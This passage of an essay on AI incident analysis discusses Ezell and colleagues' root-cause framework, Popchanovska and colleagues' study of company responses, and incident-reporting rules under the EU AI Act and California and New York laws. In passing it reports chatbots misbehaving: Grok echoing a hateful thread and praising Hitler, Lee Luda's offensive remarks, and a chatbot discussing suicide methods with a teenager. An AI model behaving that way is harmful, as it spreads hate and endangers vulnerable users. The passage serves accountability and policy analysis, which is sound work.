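Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but Ezell and colleagues treat them as results of system and contextual factors. In July 2025, Grok's error was to copy the tone of a hateful thread. The thread was a contextual factor, and the instruction to match its tone was a system factor. An analyst who recorded only the error would not have explained why Grok made it.

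Ezell and colleagues argue that public databases cannot establish root causes, because news reports lack the necessary records. One of their examples is the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, whose offensive remarks the AI Incident Database attributed to "distributional bias." This is a sensible label for a problem with the data, but it leaves out the much more useful explanation that Scatter Lab had its chatbot reply with sentences from private messages.

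To assign causes more reliably, investigators would need the complete inputs and outputs, including the system prompt and any retrieved text. They would also need a log of recent changes, the exact version of the system, and settings such as the temperature and the random seed. With these records and access to the model, they could replay the conversation.

Such records contain private conversations, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies put redacted versions in their incident reports and keep the full ones for investigators who ask. But if a parent discovers a harmful exchange months later, the company might already have deleted its copy. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default and for up to two years if someone had violated its rules.

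Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation method that separately examines the pilot's actions, the conditions around them, supervision and the organization, but the three categories in their own framework have no separate place for supervisors or managers. An analyst could therefore record the faulty system prompt under system factors without asking who approved it, which a socio-technical explanation needs to know.

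### How companies respond

Popchanovska and colleagues studied responses to incidents. They took 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one news article per entry, and used a language model to extract the reported responses and label them by type. The model found responses in about 6,900 entries. The ranges below cover the three databases.

| Reported response | Share of labeled entries |
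|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restriction of the system or its use | 20–25% |
| Compensation or other financial and market measures | 13–16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

Denial looks rare, but Popchanovska and colleagues think their figure is too low. They count a response as denial only if the company openly rejects responsibility or refuses to act, or if the article reports its silence or delay, and news outlets seldom write about a company's silence. Lawsuits and fines are public, so they are probably overrepresented in news reports compared with repairs that engineers make quietly.

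The labels also don't record which cause a company named. The study's categories could capture the improvements that Lee promised after Tay's failure, but not that he partly blamed users. The count therefore can't show how often companies blame users first, although companies must have made such statements in many of the incidents in the databases.

Popchanovska and colleagues mention a theory of crisis communication that would be more useful here. It separates responses into three types: denying a problem or blaming someone else for it, making excuses, and apologizing or compensating the victims. Classifying each company's first and last statements this way would show whether its explanation changed, as xAI's did over five days in July 2025.

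An investigation also does not mean that the public will see the results. For example, xAI's figures on Grok's instructions are unpublished. The study records what news articles reported, including companies' announced plans, but does not check whether the companies carried them out.

Individual labels are also uncertain, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the label on any one incident. When two people independently labeled 300 of the entries, they chose exactly the same set of labels for only 81. Many responses fit several categories. The language model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other, so the model was not especially unreliable.

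### What companies must report, and to whom

Laws could give investigators the records that news reports lack. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The European Commission's notice *AI Act* (2025) lists accountability and early detection of risks among the aims of this requirement. Providers report to national market surveillance authorities, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. They have between two and 15 days to do so, depending on the severity and type of incident, according to Jones Walker, another law firm.

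Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report and investigate serious incidents. Until a provider has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in ways that could hinder a later evaluation of the causes. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. High-risk systems are mainly those used for purposes such as hiring, education and credit decisions. An ordinary public chatbot usually falls outside this category, so Article 73 would not cover most of the incidents people argue about.

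The Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind leading chatbots, to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote the third draft of a code of practice, which asked signatories for a "root cause analysis" describing the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation." To answer honestly, a company would have to cover the system prompt and retrieved text as well as the user's messages. But a hateful post may not be serious enough to require a report, and the analysis goes to the authorities rather than the public.

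The reporting duties in California and New York cover rarer events. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, requires their developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, creates a similar duty. Both laws mainly address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Grok's praise of Hitler and a chatbot's harmful advice to one teenager would probably not have qualified. A report under SB 53 must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, but does not have to analyze the cause.

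Another California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and describe how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. As in the Raines' case, a count of referrals does not show whether the chatbot went on discussing suicide methods afterwards.
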